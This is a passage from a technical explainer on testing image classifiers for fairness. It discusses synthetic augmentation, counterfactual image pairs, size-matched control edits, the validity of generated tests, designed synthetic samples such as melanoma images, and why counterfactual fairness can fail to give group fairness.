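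Developers can also generate more images of the groups that are rare in the training data. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion, which creates images from written prompts. For each combination of label and attribute, such as blond men, they adapted the model to real examples, generated 5,000 images and kept the 75% that best matched the description and the real photographs. These images were not paired, unlike DeepFAIT's. They trained a classifier on the images they kept, then retrained only its last layer on the real ones.

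They measured accuracy on each group using the datasets' own test photographs, not generated images. For hair colour in CelebA, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.8% with ordinary training to 84.1% with their best method, which adapted a separate copy of the model to each cluster of similar photographs. Average accuracy across groups fell from 94.9% to 88.4%. Group-DRO, an established method that trains on the worst-performing group's errors and needs no synthetic images, reached 88.9% on the worst-performing group.

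Synthetic images were most useful when the real data was extremely unbalanced. Basu and colleagues made a version of CelebA in which 99.9% of the photographs followed the usual link between gender and hair colour. Because the data had so few blond men, they adapted the image model to blond women and prompted it to generate men. Accuracy on the worst group was 81.8% with the cluster-based method and 27.2% with Group-DRO.

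The results on UTKFace were weaker. Ordinary training reached 74.3% on the worst group. Of the methods that used synthetic images, only the cluster-based one beat it, with 76.0%, while Group-DRO reached 81.6%. In the extremely unbalanced version, the unadapted model did best, at 67.8%. Basu and colleagues found that many of the adapted models' images for the rare groups were irrelevant or unlike the real photographs.

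Combining real and synthetic images in a single stage of training also reduced performance, probably because the two kinds of image look different. Developers who add edited faces to a collection of real photographs could have the same problem. Using pairs helps somewhat, because the real and edited images in each pair have the same label. But if most discriminatory pairs come from people in their thirties, most of the edited faces will have that label, and the classifier may learn to associate traces of editing with that age group. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing a similar number of pairs from each age group, or by training on the edited faces first and then retraining the last layer on real photographs.

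## What a discriminatory pair does and does not show

A discriminatory pair proves that a classifier gave two particular images different labels. Testers usually also want to conclude that the classifier discriminates, that it would do the same with ordinary photographs, that it does so often, or that it treats whole groups unequally. Each of these conclusions needs evidence beyond the pair itself.

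### From a changed label to discrimination

Near a decision boundary, almost any small edit can change the label. A gradient search is designed to move pairs there, which Zhang and colleagues note also makes the starting image less robust. Xiao and colleagues also place faces close to the boundary, because a slight change is then enough to mislead the model. If a gender edit changes the label there, a change in lighting might have changed it too, in which case the classifier would be fragile but not especially sensitive to gender.

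Denton and colleagues' smile classifier scores each face from 0 to 1 and labels it as smiling at 0.5 or above. Edits had a larger effect on faces near this decision boundary, with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, than on faces in general, and the differences between attributes were larger there too. Testing near the boundary therefore makes a real dependence on an attribute easier to see, but it also amplifies the effect of everything else the edit changes.

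To tell whether a label changed because of the sensitive attribute or just because the image was edited, a tester needs a control: an edit of equal size that is unrelated to the attribute. If gender edits change 15% of the labels and unrelated edits change 14%, there is little reason to attribute the changes to gender.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran such a control on text and found almost exactly these figures. They gave 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient, to the language model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and rewording one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference of about seven questions.

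In their later experiments, they also had each paraphrase change about the same share of the text as the gender swap. This matters because larger paraphrases changed more answers. When a model was asked whether a patient could manage at home, its answer changed in 6% of cases after a paraphrase of 5% of the text and in 14% after a paraphrase of 60%. With matched paraphrases, they repeated an earlier study that had found medical advice to be sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant, and all five concerned emotional language in the smaller of two models.

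A control like this could be so strict that it hides real effects, so Yang and colleagues tried it on an obvious one. When they asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. They found a subtler effect when they asked another language model, Qwen3-32B, whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a man's biography into a woman's cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%, but gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. A test that only counts changed labels, as DeepFAIT's does, could easily miss a bias like this, so it is better to compare the probabilities too.

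Gender may still have an effect even if the result is no larger than the control's. The repeated medical study used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which makes it harder for the gender result to exceed the control's.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assess emergency patients, uses a different control. It replaces a patient's name with another from the same gender and race group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", which changes the text without changing the patient's apparent demographics.

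No study of gradient-generated image pairs appears to have run a size-matched control. Dash and colleagues came close when they compared skin and hair edits with brightening, which changed more labels, but they didn't match the edits in size. For DeepFAIT, the control edit would also have to go through the gradient search, because a shared perturbation might separate any two images that differ at all. A tester could proceed as follows:

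1. Take a photograph x and its gender-edited version x′. Make a third version, x″, with an edit that leaves apparent gender alone, such as a change in how light falls on the face.
2. Adjust the strength of this edit until x″ differs from x about as much as x′ does, and in the same region. In the 480 pairs of *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, the average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so a new background would be a poor match for such edits.
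3. Keep the photographs for which all three images get the same label. Run the same search, with the same step size and number of rounds, on the pair x and x′ and on the pair x and x″.
4. Count the photographs for which only one of the two searches produces different labels.

Suppose only the gender search succeeds on 180 of 1,000 photographs, and only the control search succeeds on 100. If the two kinds of edit were equally effective, the difference in counts would have a standard deviation of √280, or about 17. A difference of 80 would therefore be strong evidence that gender matters beyond the classifier's general fragility.

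#### When fragility is unfair

The best defence of a test without this control is that fragility can itself be unfair. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) describes "robustness bias", in which some groups lie closer to the decision boundary than others. The exact distance is hard to compute for a deep network, so the study estimates it with adversarial attacks and with randomized smoothing, which tests many noisy copies of an input. It finds this bias in many leading models trained on common datasets. If older women's faces lie closer to the boundary than young men's, camera blur will change more of the older women's labels, even if the classifier does not use gender or age.

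It is a real harm if one group's images tend to lie closer to the classifier's decision boundary than another's, but a discriminatory pair doesn't show this. The tester would have to measure the distance to the boundary for images of many people in each group. The pair still violates individual fairness, whatever caused the label to change, so it is reasonable to record it as a failure. The cause matters when developers try to fix the problem. If the classifier is fragile, collecting more photographs of women may not help, but training it to withstand small changes might.

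### From a generated image to a realistic one

A search can also produce images that the classifier would never receive in use. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They distinguish validity from realism, since people may still recognise a dog in a picture so altered that it no longer looks like a photograph.

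In one study, 220 people labeled images from five test generators that had fooled classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. Two automated validators, which flag images that differ too much from the training data, accepted 84% of the images. People also considered most of them valid, but often gave them a different label from the one the generator was supposed to preserve. Among the valid house numbers, an average of only 38% kept the original label. For one generator that searches latent codes, 90% of the house numbers were valid but only 9% still showed the original digit, so the classifier may have been correct about the images whose digit had changed.

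The automated validators matched human judgments about 78% of the time, but they accepted all the generated images of everyday objects, including some images from one generator that people saw as an incoherent patchwork. For that generator, the two people who checked each image agreed on only half of the images, and judged only 60% of those valid.

Newer generators haven't removed the problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders, a simpler kind of image generator. They changed the latent codes at random, kept the most promising results, and repeated this until the classifier made a mistake. Two of the study's 364 participants then checked each image. The table gives results for the larger of two step sizes. A failure counts as confirmed if both people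 considered the image valid and it kept its original label.

| Images | GAN failures | Confirmed | Diffusion failures | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96 | 42 (44%) | 87 | 12 (14%) |
| House numbers | 83 | 15 (18%) | 95 | 4 (4%) |
| Small pictures of animals and vehicles | 69 | 5 (7%) | 87 | 37 (43%) |
| Teddy bears | 85 | 23 (27%) | 87 | 46 (53%) |
| Pizzas | 99 | 44 (44%) | 73 | 63 (86%) |

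People confirmed 363 of 1,104 apparent failures, about a third, across all three kinds of generator. Diffusion models did well on detailed photographs, which is encouraging for faces, but neither study included faces or image pairs.

Lost labels are less of a problem for pairs, because the oracle only checks whether both images get the same prediction. If a search makes both faces look ten years older, the classifier should still put them in the same age group. But the same pixel change can affect two faces differently. It might deepen the wrinkles on one and barely show on another with smoother skin. So people who check generated pairs should judge whether the two faces still look the same age, as well as whether each still looks like a face.

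They could also rate realism separately. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses separate measures for whether the label survives, how realistic the image is, and how often people are unsure. It treats a recognisable but cartoon-like image as arguably not a valid test, which is stricter than Riccio and Tonella's definition.

#### Unlikely inputs as tests

Unrealistic tests are defensible because a test can expose a flaw without being a likely input. Software testers often feed programs corrupted files that no ordinary user would create. If a program crashes, they report a bug, because an attacker could exploit it and the same faulty code may also fail on normal files.

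The security half of this argument applies well to classifiers. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-level changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because such changes rarely occur unless someone creates them on purpose or a camera malfunctions. The other half is weaker, because a neural network has no faulty line for a developer to correct. A failure on a strangely patterned face may have little to do with how the network handles ordinary faces.

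Testers can check whether a generated pair reflects a wider tendency in the classifier by running the classifier on the original, unperturbed photographs. Suppose an age classifier puts the female version of a perturbed pair in an older group. If it also gives female versions higher probabilities of being older across a random sample of unperturbed pairs, the search has exposed a tendency that affects ordinary photographs. If those differences average out to zero, the generated pair is more likely to be a quirk. This check is needed because a search can make the labels differ even while it narrows the gap between the scores.

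Xiao and colleagues object that unnatural cases, such as a generated loan applicant who is ten years old, can give a false estimate of a model's fairness. The objection is strong when testers use such cases to estimate how often a model discriminates, but weaker when they use them to look for faults, provided that someone then checks whether the faults matter.

### From many pairs to a high rate of unfairness

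The search keeps only the cases that fail, so the number of discriminatory pairs it finds depends on how long it runs and how much it may change each image. A total of 10,000 therefore does not by itself show that the classifier is very unfair.

The number of failures a search finds can depend heavily on the size of its initial step. Maryam and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 99.46% accuracy, using a variational autoencoder to search from the same 99 correctly classified digits each time. The search produced 4 failures with a small initial step and 99 with a step ten times as large. The classifier was the same both times, so neither 4% nor 100% describes how often it fails in use.

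Zhang and colleagues' fairness score avoids this problem because it counts only original pairs. It still depends on which photographs the dataset contains and how well the attribute transformer edits them.

Failure counts are still useful for comparing classifiers if the starting pairs and search settings are the same. But they measure how vulnerable a classifier is to the search, not how often it treats people differently. A classifier with fewer failures may also just be more robust in general, which the control edit would reveal.

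#### Samples designed in advance

Estimating a rate requires test cases that the tester chooses before seeing the classifier's outputs. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, built such a set for systems that check whether two pictures show the same person. They generated 10,200 faces, combined them into 48,000 pairs, and collected 555,000 human annotations of the faces' attributes and of whether each pair looked like the same person. They then ran three public face recognition models on the pairs.

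Designing the test faces was meant to separate bias in the model from bias in the test set. In an ordinary photo collection, one group's pictures may be darker or blurrier, and a model may do worse on that group for this reason alone. Designed faces avoid this problem, but Jung and colleagues object that a model may behave differently on purely synthetic faces than on real ones.

In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) tested how closely synthetic images generated to specification match real ones. They trained a diffusion model on about 500,000 close-up images of skin and used it to generate images of melanoma, a dangerous kind of skin cancer. They generated 850 images for each of the 96 combinations of two sexes, eight age groups and six Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from the lightest skin (I) to the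 darkest (VI), for a total of 81,600 images.

They then measured the true positive rate, the share of melanomas that a classifier detects. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, for two of the three classifiers they tested.

| Classifier and attribute | Gap on synthetic images | Gap on real images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide, sex | 1.1 | 6.2 |
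| DeepGuide, age | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| DeepGuide, skin type | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| MelaNet, sex | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| MelaNet, age | 42.9 | 62.8 |
| MelaNet, skin type | 13.2 | 34.0 |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that synthetic and real images show similar patterns, which is true for sex. On both kinds of image, DeepGuide and MelaNet detected more melanomas in men, and the third classifier, SkinLesionDensenet, detected more in women. But the synthetic gaps were smaller in five of the six rows, so a developer who relied on them would probably underestimate the problem. Part of the difference may arise because some groups of real images are small, and chance tends to widen the gap between the best and worst of several small groups. DeepGuide also detected only about 5% of the synthetic melanomas, which leaves little room for a gap between groups.

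The results for skin type are more worrying. On real images, MelaNet did best on type I, the lightest, at 68.8%, and worst on type V, at 34.8%. On synthetic images, it did best on type VI, the darkest, at 70.0%. Someone who tested MelaNet only on synthetic images could conclude that it works particularly well for people with dark skin. Watanabe and colleagues noticed that the generated skin did not get steadily darker from type I to type VI. They point out that real images have the same problem, because lighting and camera settings vary, but the inconsistency still suggests that the generator had not learned to show skin type reliably. A designed sample prevents the search from selecting failures, but the results still depend on the quality of the images.

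### From individual fairness to group fairness

A developer might hope that a classifier that treats both images of every pair alike will also treat men and women equally as groups. Jung and colleagues tested this with two measures. Counterfactual disparity is the share of image pairs in which the two images get different labels. The disparity of equalised odds compares real people who have the same correct label but belong to different groups:

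max over y and k of | P(M(x) = k given A and y) − P(M(x) = k given B and y) |.

Here y is the correct label, k is the label the classifier M gives, and A and B are the two groups. For example, if a classifier recognises blond hair in 90% of blond women but only 43% of blond men, the disparity is at least 47 percentage points.

They trained classifiers for blond hair on CelebA in several ways. One simply added edited photographs to the training data. Another, called counterfactual pairing, also penalised the classifier for representing the two images of a pair differently, with the loss

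L_CP = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²,

where f is the classifier's internal representation or its scores. The table shows the results in per cent. The last column gives the share of labels that changed when the researchers edited only the length of the hair.

| Training | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Disparity of equalised odds | Changed by hair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 15.27 |
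| With edited photographs | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | not reported |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 20.37 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 10.85 |

Counterfactual pairing removed three quarters of the disagreements within pairs, but the gap between men and women grew from 47.10 to 51.01. That increase is small, and CelebA has few blond men, so it may partly be noise, but it is much clearer that the gap didn't shrink. The pattern was similar for smiles in LFW, where pairing cut counterfactual disparity from 18.06 to 9.20 while the gap between groups rose from 7.66 to 8.74.

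#### The role of hair length

Jung and colleagues base their explanation on the features that the edits are meant to leave unchanged, such as hair length. Training the classifier to respond similarly to both images discourages it from using features that the edits change, such as the jawline, but not from using hair length. Women in CelebA usually have longer hair, so hair length can still provide much of the information about sex. The last column of the table supports this explanation, because the classifier trained with pairing reacted more to hair length than the ordinary one did.

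An invented example shows how large the group gap can be when every pair is fair. Suppose a classifier ignores every feature that the sex edit changes. It recognises blond hair in 90% of blond people with long hair and 40% of those with short hair. If 90% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, the rates are

women: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

men: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%.

Editing an image of a man to show a woman with the same hair changes no labels, so counterfactual disparity is zero, even though the group gap is 40 points.

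Jung and colleagues also prove that if a classifier is counterfactually fair, this gap (its disparity of equalised odds) can't exceed the largest effect that the remaining correlated attribute has on its output, averaged over the features that show the true label. In the example, hair length changes the recognition rate by 50 points, so the gap could reach 50 points if all the women had long hair and all the men short hair. The gap would be zero if hair length had no effect.

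Earlier work on tabular data found that counterfactual fairness can lead to group fairness. Jung and colleagues think photographs differ because the sensitive attribute means something different in them. Recorded sex in a table usually isn't caused by anything else in the row, whereas in a photograph sex stands for a set of visible features, which can correlate with hair length or accessories without causing them.

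#### Their remedy

Counterfactual knowledge distillation is meant to keep the benefit of pairing without the extra reliance on hair. In distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". Here the teacher is an ordinarily trained classifier, which depends less on hair length than one trained with pairing. For each pair, the method averages the teacher's representations of the two images:

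t = ½ (f_teacher(x) + f_teacher(x′)).

It then trains the student to produce t for both x and x′. Because both images have the same target, the student learns to treat them alike. The target also keeps the student close to the teacher's more moderate use of hair. Jung and colleagues' full version adds the pairing loss.

On CelebA, this cut counterfactual disparity to 4.44 and the disparity of equalised odds to 13.23, but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Pairing alone gave a lower counterfactual disparity, 2.53, but on a test set of 230 edited images the difference is only four or five pairs. On LFW, distillation reached 7.94 and 1.88, better than pairing on both measures.

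These results support the explanation, but hair length is only one attribute that the edits leave unchanged, and others may contribute. Jung and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly on altered pictures of animals and vehicles, where one kind of image noise stood in for sex and another for hair length. The student's group gap tended to be larger when the teacher relied more on the noise that stood in for hair length. The gap was 12.65 with the teacher that relied on it most and 4.01 with a teacher trained on data without the correlation.

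Good scores on group fairness don't guarantee that a classifier treats both images in a pair alike, either. On LFW, one method designed for group fairness cut the disparity of equalised odds from 7.66 to 2.15 but left counterfactual disparity at 16.07, close to the original 18.06.

Pair tests can still help explain a group gap. A gap of 47 points shows that a classifier works worse for blond men, but not which features are responsible. Changing one visible feature at a time can help identify them, as the hair-length edits did. A tester who wants evidence about group fairness from pairs should therefore also edit the features correlated with the sensitive attribute, and measure error rates on real photographs.

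### The categories behind the test

Every pair also depends on someone's choice of categories. Jung and colleagues use the word "sex" instead of "gender" because they edit physical features and don't want to suggest anything about social identity. They acknowledge that two values can't fully represent those features. GPT-4o, a language model, listed 20 masculine and feminine features, and the researchers chose nine with advice from fairness experts. Their test therefore partly reflects how a language model describes the way men and women look.

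Zhang and colleagues took gender and race labels for the celebrities in VGGFace from a fan website and checked them by hand. Their example of a race edit turns a "Caucasian" face into an "African" one. Each of these labels covers people who look very different, so a classifier could pass such a test and still treat people with lighter and darker brown skin differently.

Checking that an edited face matches its label doesn't show whether the label is a good one. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, GPT-4o recognised the intended race in 97.9% of the images checked and the intended gender in all of them. The edits were therefore easy to recognise, but an editor that gave every face the most stereotypical features of its category would also score well.

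Denton and colleagues cite critics who think the idea of changing a person's race while keeping everything else the same rests on a misunderstanding of how race operates in society. Race affects where people live, how others treat them and what opportunities they have, and editing a photograph changes none of that. This objection is weaker when the test concerns only how a classifier responds to a person's appearance, since the classifier receives only the picture, but it is stronger if a company uses the result to claim that its whole hiring system is fair.

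In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) extend this criticism to the whole field. They argue that fairness testing "should not be reduced to a single adequacy metric or error distribution", because numbers don't measure how people experience a failure. A small difference in error rates can have serious consequences in health care, and a mistake that looks trivial in the results can feel like one more insult to someone who encounters such mistakes often. They also object to Western categories that testers present as universal, and to tests that treat the majority group's results as the standard. In their view, the communities a system affects should help decide what counts as a failure and be able to refuse the system altogether.

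This position paper has no experiments and gives little guidance on what to do when communities disagree, though it argues that testers should treat such conflicts as part of their work. Some of its points apply directly to image pairs. A fairness coverage of 80% does not show who the failures would harm, or how badly. Testing one attribute at a time, as DeepFAIT does with race and gender, can miss problems that affect, for example, only Black women. Testers could add pairs in which both attributes change. They could also ask people from the affected groups to help write the instructions for annotators, including which changes to a face count as a change of gender or race.
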